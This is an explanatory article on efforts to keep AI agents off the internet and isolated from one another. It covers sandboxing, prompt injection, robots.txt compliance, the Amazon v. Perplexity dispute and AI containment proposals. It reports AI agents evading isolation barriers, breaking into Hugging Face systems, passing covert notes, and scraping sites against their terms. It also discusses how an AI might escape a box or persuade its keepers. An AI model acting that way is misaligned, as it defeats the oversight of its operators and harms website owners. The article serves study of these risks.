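# Calls to keep AI systems off the internet and apart from one another, and why such limits have been hard to enforce

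## What it means to keep an AI system off the internet or apart from other AI systems

Since the early 1990s, computer scientists, companies and lawmakers have tried to limit what programs that act on their own may reach on computer networks. Early limits applied to the robots that collect web pages for search engines. Recent ones apply to AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps by acting through software as well as answering in text. These limits often involve keeping an AI system off the internet, wholly or in part, or preventing it from exchanging messages with other AI systems. Researchers use "containment" ("boxing" or "confinement" in older texts) to mean keeping a system in an environment from which it can affect the outside only through approved channels.

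### How text becomes a web request

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text and produces text. By itself it cannot open a web page or send an email. It does these things through tool use, in which surrounding software treats part of the model's output as a request, carries it out and returns the result to the model.

Suppose someone asks an agent to find a train from Leeds to York on Friday morning and book it. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for programmers, divides the process into five steps. For the train they run roughly like this:

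1. The software sends the model the user's request and a list of the available tools, say `search_trains` and `book_train`, with a description of each and the inputs it needs.
2. In place of an ordinary answer, the model produces a short structured text that names `search_trains` and fills in Leeds, York and the date.
3. The software recognises this text as a request, contacts the railway's website and receives a timetable.
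4. The software sends the conversation back to the model with the timetable added.
5. The model produces either a final answer or another request, here one for `book_train` with the 9.15 filled in, and the software returns to step 3.

The loop repeats as long as the model's output is a request to use a tool. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, "the model never runs anything on its own". So a model without tools has no internet access, whatever it writes, and every request passes through software that could block it. A company that didn't want its train-finder to spend money could leave `book_train` off the list of tools.

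A limit is fairly easy to impose on an agent that has only narrow tools, such as one for looking up a timetable. Many agents have much broader tools. Anthropic publishes standard formats for several common tools, including one for running commands on a computer and one for controlling a browser. When an agent has a tool that runs commands, the surrounding software runs whatever program the model has written, and that program may open network connections of its own. Checking the list of tools is then not enough, and the limit has to be imposed on the computer that runs the program.

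Developers often run an agent's actions in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, while the model itself usually runs elsewhere. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes a system in which the testing software sits outside the sandbox and sends commands into it for the model. The institute grades isolation separately for tools, the host machine and the network, because a sandbox can prevent an agent from damaging the host machine and still leave it with internet access.

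It also matters whose computers carry out the request. An application's developer runs most tools, but Anthropic runs web search and page fetching on its own machines. One message from the developer can trigger several searches before a reply comes back. The developer can turn these tools on or off but isn't involved between searches.

### How much of the internet a system can reach

An AI system has internet access if it can send requests, directly or through another service, to machines outside its operator's network. OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, the manual page for the cloud version of its coding agent, Codex, describes different degrees of access as ordinary settings.

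The lowest setting, which is the default, gives the agent no internet access. The next allows only approved addresses. OpenAI supplies a list of about seventy, mostly sites from which programmers download software, and users can add their own. The last setting allows every address. A separate switch makes access read-only, so that the agent can fetch web pages but not submit or change anything. It could look up the train to York, for example, but not book it. A user can combine this switch with the approved list, so that the agent can only read, and only from approved sites.

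An AI system described as "off" the internet may be cut off for only part of a task. In Codex, the scripts that prepare the computer for a task run with full internet access, and the block begins when the agent takes over.

Read-only access can still leak private information, because a request to fetch a page is itself a message to the machine that holds the page. OpenAI tried to limit this risk with Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting for people with sensitive data. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that browsing in this mode uses only stored copies of pages, so that no live request leaves the company's network. The concern is prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in a web page or file and the model follows them as though they came from the user. Stored pages can still contain such instructions. The setting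 makes it harder for stolen information to get out, but OpenAI's help page for the feature, *Lockdown Mode*, does not guarantee that it will prevent this.

An air gap is stricter than all of these settings because it physically separates a computer from every outside network. Air gaps are rare for commercial agents, which mostly work with things that are online.

### Which other systems it can exchange messages with

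The second restriction is on agent-to-agent calls, in which one AI agent asks another for information or to do part of a task. Developers often want agents to make these calls. A coding agent, for example, may have a second agent test a program. Open standards now exist for connecting agents to tools (the Model Context Protocol, or MCP) and to agents from other makers (Agent2Agent, or A2A). But developers sometimes want to keep agents apart, above all in evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do. If two copies of a model can share information during a test, the result no longer measures what one copy can do.

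The two restrictions are independent in principle. Agents can work together on a closed network, and a single agent can browse the web without a tool for calling other agents. In practice, the restrictions overlap. An agent without internet access gains it indirectly if it can send requests to an agent that has it. Two agents can also exchange messages through any place where both can read and write, whether or not anyone intended that use. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, lists shared documents, code repositories and task queues among such places. Biologists call this pattern stigmergy. For example, ants follow a scent trail left by another ant, without any direct signal between them.

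An experiment by Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), described in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, shows how little it takes to connect AI systems. Each of four agents received a short piece of arithmetic and a place to save notes, which the instructions presented as a convenience for the agent's own work. Two of the agents held halves of one problem. One had to add up the digits of 659838 (39), the other the digits of 861298 (34), and both had to report the product, 1326, though neither had the other's number. The instructions didn't mention other agents or sharing, but all the notes went into a single store.

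With OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, both agents reached the right answer in 49 of 50 runs, and in 47 of 50 when a second researcher independently rebuilt the experiment. When the team gave each agent a private store and changed nothing else, success fell to 0 of 50 in both versions.

The result depended heavily on the model and the wording of the instructions. Some models hardly ever saved their half, so there was nothing for the other agent to find. When the instructions included a routine line about checking the workspace again before submitting, at least one GPT-6 Astra agent read another's note in all 50 runs. With that line deleted, this happened in 1 of 50. But across the main study, in 493 of the 501 runs where a listing showed an agent someone else's entry, the agent then read it. Abrahamsson and colleagues conclude that a model's apparent reticence is no substitute for the safeguard of separate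 storage.

None of this shows that the agents meant to communicate. GPT-6 Astra saved its half just as often when no other agent could see it, which looks more like note-keeping than signalling. The task also made the missing value easier to find, because its text named the value and so revealed the label the partner was likely to save it under. Agents with unrelated jobs would have a harder search. Still, information that passes between agents unintentionally is a problem for anyone trying to keep them apart.

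The internet is a very large shared place of this kind. OpenAI's ready-made list for Codex includes GitHub, where anyone with an account can publish code and comments. Two agents that are both allowed to post there can leave text for each other, even without a tool for agent-to-agent calls. Keeping agents apart therefore usually means limiting what they can write to, on the internet and on the operator's own machines.

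### Who imposes a limit, and who can check it

The weakest way to impose a limit is a voluntary code. The standard example is robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner lists the pages that automated visitors should stay away from. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026), which proposes a successor, calls the current arrangement an honor system. It works only if the operators of visiting programs choose to comply. The website's owner can check the record of visits, but a program that gives a false name is hard to tell from a person using a browser.

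Whoever runs the computer or network enforces a technical barrier, so it does not depend on the agent's cooperation. That operator is also best placed to check the barrier, by reading the logs and trying to get past it from inside. For example, GitHub puts a firewall around its Copilot coding agent by default. When the firewall blocks a request, the user sees a warning with the address and the command responsible. GitHub acknowledges that the firewall does not cover tools connected through MCP or programs started during setup, and that a sophisticated attack may get past it. Users who control a project's settings can also switch it off.

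Outsiders mostly have to trust the operator's claim that a barrier works, and the operator can be wrong. In 2026, OpenAI's models got around barriers meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and a test environment that Anthropic believed was offline had internet access.

A limit can also be a developer's product decision about which abilities to offer and to whom. Examples include ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode and Anthropic's default setting for cloud sessions of its coding agent, which allows network access only to approved addresses. The developer enforces such a decision, usually with a technical barrier, and can reverse it at the next release. Customers can check part of it by using the product, but they cannot see what the developer allows its unreleased models to do in its own laboratories.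 Users can sometimes override the limit themselves, as when a personal ChatGPT user turns Lockdown Mode off for a single chat.

Law is the only one of the four that can bind a company against its will, though a company legally required to isolate a system still needs a barrier that works. Regulators and courts enforce the law within their own borders. If the law lets a regulator demand records or test a system, the regulator may find a breach itself. Otherwise, it has to wait for a company, a victim or a journalist to report one.

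### Why people want such limits, and why others resist them

The most obvious reason to limit an agent's access is to prevent harm to outsiders. An agent that can send requests anywhere can break into other people's systems or damage them by accident, and it can also leak its own user's data. When UK AISI released its sandboxing tools in August 2025, it said its primary concern at the time was accidental damage to infrastructure, but it was already testing whether agents could escape.

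A more speculative worry is that an AI system could copy itself. A model is a set of files, and a system that could send those files to an outside computer and run them there might keep running after its operator switched off the original. Cutting the internet connection is an obvious precaution, although the danger is real only if the system is capable, can access the files and has a good deal of computing power available elsewhere.

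The case for keeping agents apart rests on what they can do together. OpenAI observed after the 2026 incident that agents pooling their work across separate tests can achieve far more than any one of them alone, so testing agents singly would understate the danger. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a law firm's summary of that report, also highlights the point that agents' greater autonomy makes it harder for people to step in before a failure does harm. Official guidance now reflects such concerns. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* includes among its principles for agents least privilege (giving a system only the access its task needs), stability among multiple agents, and human oversight.

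However, connection is most of what makes an agent useful. A coding agent that is fully offline cannot download the software its program depends on, so the default lists of approved addresses consist largely of download sites. In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT loses its agent mode and its tool for long research tasks. OpenAI says most users do not need the setting. It also says that connected products can be more helpful, but that the industry has not yet fully addressed some of the risks. Someone also has to work out which addresses a task needs, which OpenAI warns can take trial and error.

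Such limits can also be opposed on principle. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) argues that people should ordinarily be entitled to use online services through an agent they have authorised, and that a platform that restricts agents should have to point to a concrete or reasonably expected harm. This argument is strongest for an agent that openly does what its user could do by hand, such as booking a train ticket. It is much weaker for an unreleased model under test, which has no customers to serve.

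Competition also pushes companies to connect their agents, since a company that is the only one to keep its agents disconnected may lose customers to one that does not. Clem Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, told Fortune that collaboration between agents was a trend in the industry (*OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months*, 2026). His company, whose systems OpenAI's agents had broken into weeks earlier, hosts spaces where people can add their agents to a shared message board.

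## Voluntary rules for web robots, from 1993 to today's AI agents

In 1993 an undergraduate at MIT wrote the World Wide Web Wanderer, the first known program to roam the web by itself, to measure how fast the web was growing. Such a program loads a page, collects the links on it, loads the pages they lead to and repeats the process. JumpStation, the first search engine to rely on one, followed shortly afterwards, according to *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (Kim, Bock and colleagues, 2025). People called these programs robots, spiders or wanderers, and now usually call them crawlers.

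### Koster's guidelines and the robots.txt file

Martijn Koster, who worked at the British firm Nexor, ran a server that robots visited often. Koster (1993), *Guidelines for Robot Writers*, begins with the heading "Reconsider", because he thought there were already plenty of robots and they strained networks and servers all over the world. He advised anyone who still wanted to build one to put its name and a contact address in every request, test it on local machines first and stay logged in while it ran. He also wrote that a program had no need to rush, so fetching one page a minute was a lot better than one a second, and one every five minutes was better still.

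Koster's examples of bad behaviour were small by later standards. One robot had fetched the same hundred or so documents three times in four days, and nobody saw results from it. The Fish search, an add-on to the Mosaic browser, had once fetched 25 documents in under a minute. Koster also asked robot authors not to bypass barriers just to show that access to the web is hard to limit. Someone had done this to him, and he had been "ready to strangle this person".

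The guidelines gave server owners no way to tell a visiting robot which pages to avoid. Koster proposed one in an email to a mailing list of web developers on 25 February 1994. In *Important*, Koster (1994) wrote that robots "exist and will never go away" and asked readers not to reopen the debate about whether they were good or bad. He reported that the major robot authors already supported his idea. By 30 June, most of the authors on a mailing list about robots had agreed on a text.

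That text, The Web Robots Pages' *A Standard for Robot Exclusion* (1994), describes the problems that prompted it. Some robots had swamped servers with rapid requests or fetched the same files repeatedly. Others had entered unsuitable parts of a site, such as endless trees of generated pages, or scripts that cast a vote or had some other effect when loaded.

The remedy is a plain text file named robots.txt, which the owner puts at the top level of the website. A robot is supposed to fetch this file before anything else. It might contain these three lines:

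```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /vote/
Disallow: /drafts/
```

The asterisk means that the rule applies to every robot. The other two lines each give the start of addresses that robots should not visit, so the second line covers every address under /vote/, including /vote/yes and /vote/no. A single slash after "Disallow:" puts the whole site off limits, and a blank leaves it open. The site's owner can also write separate rules for particular robots by name, for example to allow one search engine and exclude the rest. With a later addition, Crawl-delay, the owner can ask robots to wait a set number of seconds between requests. Many sites use it, although it never became part of the official protocol, which the Internet Engineering Task Force codified in 2022.

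The 1994 text describes the standard as voluntary and "not enforced by anybody". Most robot authors followed it as a courtesy to the rest of the web.

The voluntary rules worked fairly well at first, probably for two reasons. Very few people wrote robots, so a complaint on the right mailing list would reach most of them. Both sides also benefited, since search engines needed websites to stay open and most website owners wanted people to find their sites.

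### Two papers on agents from 1994

One of Koster's examples of a well-behaved robot was the RBSE Spider, which David Eichmann had built at the University of Houston–Clear Lake. In *Ethical Web Agents*, a paper from later that year, Eichmann considered the agents that would follow spiders and assumed that there were "no reasonable means of preventing their proliferation". He thought agents were so useful on the chaotic web that people would keep using them, even if the agents had to imitate human users to avoid detection. He proposed a code of ethics because, in his view, trying to keep agents out would mostly lead to disguised ones.

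Eichmann divided agents into two kinds. A service agent gathers information for many people, as a search engine's spider does, while a user agent works directly for one person. Both, he wrote, should be traceable to whoever is behind them and should limit how often and how fast they make requests. Service agents also have a duty of "respect", which means observing the limits set by a server's operator. His list for user agents doesn't include this duty. He wrote that they should put the right questions to the right servers and not let a user's request have unexpected consequences. Eichmann may have thought that a program working for one person would burden servers too little to need a rule about respect. The difference between the lists became important later, because website owners and AI companies now disagree over whether an agent sent by a user has to obey a site's rules at all.

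Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni at the University of Washington worried about a different danger, an agent that does damage while following orders. They worked on "softbots", software robots that pursue a user's goal by issuing ordinary computer commands, such as those that search, compress or delete files. In *The First Law of Robotics*, subtitled "a call to arms", Weld and Etzioni (1994) imagine a softbot that is told to free up disk space and does so by deleting irreplaceable documents that had no backup. They warn that society will reject autonomous agents unless researchers find a credible way to make them safe.

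Their own attempt gives the agent a list of conditions that it must not upset. One of them looks like this:

dont-disturb( written.to.tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file) )

The symbol ∨ means "or", so the condition is that any item *f* is on a backup tape or still exists as a file. Let W₀ be the state of the world before the agent starts and Wⱼ the state after its *j*th action. A plan satisfies dont-disturb(C) if, for every *j* and every item that C could apply to, C holds in Wⱼ whenever it held in W₀. The rule therefore covers only new damage, and the agent doesn't have to restore a file that someone had already deleted without a backup. Two such constraints can never contradict each other, because an agent that does nothing satisfies them all.

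Before the softbot adds an action to its plan, it compares each effect of that action with each constraint. Suppose it is considering deleting a file called paper.tex, which isn't on tape. It has four possible responses to a threatened violation:

1. It can go ahead if the effect was already true at the start, so that the action does no new harm.
2. If the harmful effect happens only under some condition, it can make sure that the condition is false.
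3. It can make another part of the constraint true, in this case by copying paper.tex to tape.
4. It can drop the action and look for a different plan.

For paper.tex only the last two are available. The file does exist at the start, and deleting it removes it under all conditions.

A weaker constraint, "restore", applies only when the plan ends. For example, a softbot that unpacks old mail files to search them should pack them up again. In Weld and Etzioni's ranking, a dont-disturb constraint overrides the user's command, which overrides a restore constraint. They showed that the safety check took little computation, while the more general approaches they had looked at were too slow.

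They acknowledged that the method assumes the agent knows everything relevant about its world, that nothing else changes that world, and that every action has entirely predictable effects. None of these assumptions is true on the web. They also had no good way to limit how much of a resource an agent may use up, and they weren't sure that constraints of this kind were the right way to represent harm. They sketched how an agent might also stop a person from harming herself, but guessed that users would find this extremely annoying.

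The check is also harder to apply to present-day agents than to softbots, because it needs a complete list, written in formal logic, of what each action does. A softbot had such a list for its few dozen commands, but an agent built on a language model can press any button on any website, and nobody has written down what all those buttons do.

### How far AI crawlers obey robots.txt

For a long time, websites used robots.txt mainly to tell search engines what they could crawl. Then companies that build language models began sending out crawlers too, to collect training text or find material for answers, and sites could no longer expect visitors in return for being crawled. *terms.txt* (2026), which proposes a replacement for robots.txt, reports that site owners reacted quickly. Between April 2023 and April 2024, rules against AI crawlers grew from covering almost none of the text in large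 training collections to covering more than 5% of it, and more than a quarter of the text from the most actively maintained sites.

Website owners differ on whether to admit AI crawlers. OpenAI's training crawler, GPTBot, is both the AI crawler that sites most often exclude by name and the one they most often admit by name. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) summarises research in which reputable news sites restricted AI crawlers far more often than misinformation sites did. If crawlers obey these restrictions, AI systems may lose a larger share of reliable material than of misinformation.

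Researchers can check whether bots obey robots.txt by examining websites' records of visits. Kim and colleagues, at Duke University, studied about 3.9 million requests to 36 of the university's websites over 40 days in early 2025 and found 130 bots that identified themselves by name. For the main experiment, they changed the robots.txt file on one busy site every two weeks. The original file closed only three small areas to bots. The second asked bots to wait 30 seconds between pages, the third left only one directory open, and the fourth closed the whole site. At the university's request, eight bots, mostly from search engines, were exempt from the two strictest versions.

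The table gives the share of each group's behaviour that fitted each rule. Crawlers for search-engine optimisation check how well sites rank in search results. A headless browser runs without a screen, and programs often use one to collect pages.

| Kind of bot | Wait 30 seconds | One directory only | Whole site closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistants | 91% | 13% | 100% |
| AI search crawlers | 90% | 67% | 35% |
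| AI training-data crawlers | 56% | 35% | 77% |
| Search-optimisation crawlers | 65% | 83% | 64% |
| Headless browsers | 4% | 28% | 1% |
| All bots | 62% | 31% | 26% |

Compliance fell as the rules became stricter. The first column overstates compliance, because many of the bots were already leaving 30 seconds between pages before they were asked to. The row for AI assistants is also less general than it appears, since its figures are the same as those for a single bot, ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages when someone using ChatGPT needs them. Oddly, this bot mostly ignored a partial ban and then obeyed a total one.

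Compliance varied more between companies than between groups. When robots.txt closed the whole site, GPTBot, Anthropic's ClaudeBot and Amazon's Amazonbot requested only that file. Apple has publicly promised that its crawler respects robots.txt, but only 4% of the crawler's requests complied. ByteDance and Perplexity had made no such promise, and the compliance rates of their crawlers were 3% and 20%.

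In each of the two strictest tests, 15 of 47 bots never opened robots.txt. Fewer than 40% of AI assistants and AI search crawlers rechecked it within a week, so a new ban may take quite a while to have any effect. Bots posing as other bots explain a little of the disobedience. For instance, of 9,103 requests in Googlebot's name, 33 came from networks that Google doesn't normally use.

These findings come from one university, and the strict rules were in force on only one site. The study also measured only whether bots that gave a name followed the rules. Bots that pose as ordinary browsers don't appear in the table, so the figures probably overstate how well bots as a whole follow the rules.

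More recent results are worse for website owners. Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, tested AI search agents, which fetch pages to answer a user's question. They covered the search services that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google sell to programmers, and the consumer apps of ten services. OpenAI and xAI did not honour robots.txt. None of the services acted on Retry-After, a signal that an overloaded server sends to tell visitors to come back later. The OpenAI result is hard to reconcile with ChatGPT-User's perfect score under the total ban in 2025. OpenAI may have changed its practice, or the two studies may have tested different parts of its system.

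In August 2025 Cloudflare, a company that protects websites from unwanted traffic, accused Perplexity of concealing the identity of crawlers it used to fetch pages from sites that had excluded its crawler.

An agent can also read the rules and still break them. *ScrapeBench* (2026) tested whether AI agents would scrape, or systematically copy, websites that prohibit it. One agent, built on OpenAI's GPT, opened robots.txt in every trial and the site's terms of service in 82.8%, but it complied in only 14.2%. Agents gave reasons for their actions in 535 of 1,260 trials. Of the reasons they gave for scraping a site that explicitly prohibited it, 69.7% relied on robots.txt, which permitted scraping, and disregarded the terms of service, which did not. A model's stated reason isn't always the real cause of its behaviour, but if these reasons are roughly right, a permissive robots.txt can undercut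 a ban that the owner has written elsewhere. When the instructions contained a stern legal warning, most agents stopped opening the two documents, even when they were given the links.

### Robot or visitor?

Companies that ignore robots.txt when acting for a user can argue that it was written for a different kind of program. The 1994 standard defines a robot as a program that visits many pages by following links. Browsers have never had to obey robots.txt, because a person chooses what to open. An agent asked to open one page and report its contents looks much more like a browser than like the Wanderer.

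As Chen and colleagues observe, a search agent resembles a browser when it fetches a page for one user. But it then rewrites the page, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI keep the copy, sometimes for a day or more, and use it to answer other people's questions. This reuse makes the agent more than a visitor to the site. An agent can also open hundreds of pages for a single question, so one user's request can put as much load on a server as a small crawler would.

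The difficulty has existed as long as the rules have. The Fish search ran inside one person's browser and looked for pages that person wanted. Koster accurately listed it among his examples of bad robots, and Eichmann, also accurately, described it as the one clear case of a user agent.

A sensible rule would probably depend on what the agent does. Reading one page for one person could count as a visit, and storing pages or working through a whole site as crawling. But a website's operator sees only the requests, and often can't tell what the agent will do with the page.

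A website's operator may not even know that an agent is visiting. Traditional crawlers are fairly easy to spot. *Whose Agent Are You?*, a 2026 study of how to identify web agents, compared agents with 30 human volunteers and three widely used crawlers. None of the crawlers ran the small programs built into most modern pages. Browsing agents do run them, because they usually work through a real browser.

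For *FP-Agent*, Wang (2026) built a website to record how seven browsing agents and a group of people booked a flight, went shopping and took part in a forum. The technical details a browser gives away were of limited use because several agents shared them. Typing, scrolling and mouse movements worked much better. A detector that used them caught all seven agents, while Cloudflare's detection caught one.

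Detecting agents by how they move a mouse helps website owners only while those movements remain unusual. A developer who wants an agent to pass as a person can try to change them. Detection by behaviour also risks shutting out people who use a computer in unusual ways, such as with a screen reader or by voice.

Signed identities would avoid the guessing. The company behind an agent would cryptographically sign each request, and the website would check the signature against a key the company has published. Any program can copy another's name today, but it couldn't produce the signature without the company's secret key. Signatures would have exposed the false Googlebots, and they would let a site admit one company's agents and refuse another's with some confidence.

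Signatures would do nothing about agents that don't sign their requests. A site could block all unsigned requests, but that would also block ordinary people, whose browsers don't sign theirs. A signature also doesn't prove that a user asked for what the agent is doing, or that the agent will behave well once it is in. Signing can even put an honest company at a disadvantage, because an agent that identifies itself is easy to block, while one that doesn't may get through. In its dispute with Perplexity, Amazon was asking for this kind of identification.

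### Amazon's lawsuit over the Comet browser

In 2025, the AI start-up Perplexity released Comet, a web browser that runs on the user's computer and includes an optional agent called the Assistant. *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, a 2026 appeals court opinion by Judge Milan Smith, describes what happens when a user asks the Assistant to find something on Amazon. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. The requests to Amazon come from the user's computer, and the Assistant can work inside the user's Amazon account.

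Amazon had objected before Comet came out. In a letter of 31 October 2025 to Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, Amazon (2025) said Perplexity had once agreed to keep its agents out of the store until the two companies settled on terms. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports that, according to the complaint, Amazon put up a technical barrier against Comet on 19 August 2025, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got past it.

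The dispute centred on the User-agent label, the same short piece of text that Koster had asked robot authors to fill in. Perplexity chose not to use a label that would have shown when an agent was active and let Amazon block the Assistant. The companies disagree about whether Perplexity knowingly changed the label after Amazon's first successful block.

Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, and under a similar Californian law. The federal law applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and obtains information from it. A private company that sues must also show a loss of at least $5,000.

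Amazon argued that a customer's permission didn't replace its own, and that Perplexity was responsible because its servers directed all the Assistant's actions. It relied on an earlier case in which a court held Power Ventures liable for continuing to send messages through Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop. Perplexity replied that none of its computers had ever connected to Amazon's. It said the customer was using Comet much as an Apple customer uses Safari, which can also fill in an address at checkout.

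The district court sided with Amazon in March 2026, though the judge, Maxine Chesney, had called the decision close. She found strong evidence that Comet entered customers' password-protected accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. Her preliminary injunction, a temporary order pending a full decision, barred Perplexity from sending agents into those parts of Amazon's systems. It also required the company to destroy the data it had obtained there, eWeek reports in *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. The appeals court suspended the order within days, so it had little practical effect.

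On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, threw out the injunction. The law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, and Smith read this to mean a person or a company. The Assistant is neither, however advanced, so he treated it as a tool and concluded that the customer was using it to access Amazon's computers. Perplexity received screenshots and sent back instructions, but this alone did not amount to accessing Amazon's servers. Smith added that because the law is mainly a criminal one, courts should resolve its ambiguities in favour of the accused. On Amazon's reading, customers who used Comet to shop could have been guilty of helping with a crime.

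The court ruled narrowly, leaving open whether Perplexity might be liable under other kinds of law or on different facts, for example if it controlled the Assistant more closely. The technical design seems to have mattered a good deal. Comet runs on the customer's machine, but some agents use a browser on their maker's computers, which then contact the shop directly. A court could follow this opinion and still decide such a case the other way.

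Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling and called Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, MediaPost reports in *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon accuses Perplexity in the complaint of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted, and that Amazon now relies on contract law. The case continues in the district court.

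### Who gets to decide whether an agent may enter

EFF, a digital rights group that filed a brief in the case, defends Comet by arguing that customers operate the tool, so Perplexity itself never accesses Amazon's computers. The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union also urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the hacking law. Their concern makes sense beyond shopping, because a website that could make access a crime simply by objecting would have a great deal of power over which software people use to read it. Amazon also has a commercial interest in the case, since it launched its own agent products in 2025. Perplexity called Amazon's demands bullying in a blog post quoted in Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over 'Agentic' Shopping Tool* (2025).

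Amazon argued that a shop may decide whom it deals with. It wrote that "Perplexity's trespass involves code rather than a lockpick" and that this made it no less unlawful. It compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it said should work openly and leave restaurants free to refuse. It also argued that the Assistant might not choose the best price or delivery option, that customers might blame Amazon for the result, and that Comet brought security risks. The appeals court found the evidence for these harms weak. Amazon's security expert described only one risk involving a shopping website, and that site was not Amazon's.

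Amazon has a stronger case when it complains that the agent hid. Even if customers have every right to use an agent, that doesn't give the agent a right to go unannounced. Even Eichmann, who asked little of user agents, wanted their activities to be easy to see and trace. But once an agent announces itself, the shop can refuse it for any reason, including that it competes with the shop's own agent. A rule that agents must identify themselves and a rule that large platforms must give a reason for refusing them are easier to accept together than separately. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* proposes roughly this combination, but neither side in this case is offering it.

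The Ninth Circuit noted that the ruling doesn't stop Amazon from regulating access through its terms of service with customers. Amazon has also kept its technical defences. On 20 September 2026, the day before it filed the new complaint, it began blocking Muse, an AI assistant from Meta. Amazon said that Muse didn't identify itself while browsing and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent cannot see passwords, and it had declined to remove Amazon from the product. Customers who sent Muse to the store now saw a notice that an unauthorised AI agent was violating the conditions of use they had agreed to.

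## Proposals to seal advanced AI inside a closed environment

Rules such as robots.txt only restrain programs whose makers choose to follow them. Around 2010, some philosophers and computer scientists began to ask how people could contain an AI system that might try to get around its limits. They mostly had in mind systems that did not exist yet, such as artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at most intellectual tasks, and superintelligence, which would far surpass them. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, had already suggested in 1986 that people could confine such machines and study their output safely.

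### Chalmers's simulated world

The philosopher David Chalmers proposed, in a talk in October 2009 and a paper the next year, that researchers should first create advanced AI inside a simulated world. The system could act freely there, and its makers would watch how it behaved before deciding whether to give it access to the real world. Chalmers called his ideal a "leakproof" singularity, where "singularity" means the rapid growth in intelligence that might follow once AI systems can design better ones. His rules, as a blogger recorded them in *the leakproof singularity* (2009), included "no external input" and "no red pills". In the film *The Matrix*, taking a red pill lets people leave a simulated world, and Chalmers wanted no action in his simulation to have that effect.

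Chalmers concluded that a perfectly leakproof simulated world is impossible, or at least pointless, because people have to observe the system to get anything from it, and observing it lets information out. Its makers could also choose to give it more access, and a system that could talk to them might persuade them to, perhaps by describing the diseases it would cure. Chalmers therefore wanted to restrict what information entered the simulation as well. The makers would not converse with the system or give it human writing, from which it could learn how people think. They would also leave as few signs as possible that anyone had designed its world.

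Chalmers thought even these precautions would almost certainly fail against a superintelligence that wanted to get out, but they might work on earlier, weaker systems and give people time to study them. If a system seemed benign, its makers could remove the barriers in stages, starting with limited communication. If it didn't, they could leave it isolated or run the simulation more slowly. He was reluctant to have them switch the simulation off, because that would be a form of genocide if the AI systems inside were conscious.

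Today's language models break Chalmers's rule about input before anyone uses them, because they learn from an enormous amount of human writing. Developers could hardly go back to that rule, since most of what these models can do comes from that writing.

### Systems that only answer questions

In *Leakproofing the singularity* (2011), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, tried to turn Chalmers's ideal into a working procedure. He started from a computer security problem that Butler Lampson had raised in 1973, which was how to run an untrusted program without letting it pass information to anyone except its caller.

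Yampolskiy restates Lampson's rules in a later essay, *The AI containment problem*. The strictest rule forbids a confined program from calling any other program. Another requires the operator to confine any untrusted program that the confined program calls. This second rule would also apply to calls between today's AI agents. Lampson also distinguished legitimate channels, such as a text terminal, from covert ones, which the designers never meant to carry information.

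Yampolskiy's protocol severely limits the AI's permitted communication with its operators. They may ask only questions that have two possible answers, both about equally likely, and that people could also answer without the AI. A group of experts can review each question first. The AI answers with a single bit, 0 or 1, which leaves very little room for a hidden message. Ten such answers can distinguish at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024, messages, far fewer than a page of ordinary text can.

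The same arithmetic limits what people can learn from the system. It is also hard to think of a question worth asking a superintelligence that people could answer without it. The best candidates are probably questions that people could answer only very slowly, such as whether a long calculation gives a particular result.

Yampolskiy thought that secure confinement was unlikely to last and hoped his protocol would give researchers "a little more time" to find a permanent solution. He also thought that nobody should ever let an AI out of its box. Chalmers doubted this because he expected that someone would eventually build an unconfined system, and he thought it would be better for the first one to be benign. His view fits Yampolskiy's pessimism about confinement better than Yampolskiy's ban on release does. If confinement will eventually fail, a planned release of a well-tested system looks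 preferable to an unplanned one.

A looser arrangement is Oracle AI, a system that only answers questions, including open-ended ones. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) reviewed ways of controlling such a system and found the results mostly discouraging. They wanted physical confinement in every case but didn't think it was enough, and they warned against relying on a simulated world. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a related paper by Armstrong, points out that people might become dependent on an Oracle. Armstrong still considered Oracles strictly safer than AI systems that can act. This seems right for a given system, because one that can act can usually also answer questions.

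ChatGPT was close to an Oracle when OpenAI released it in 2022, since it could only reply in text. But anyone with an account could question it, not just a small group of trained gatekeepers.

### Containers for testing

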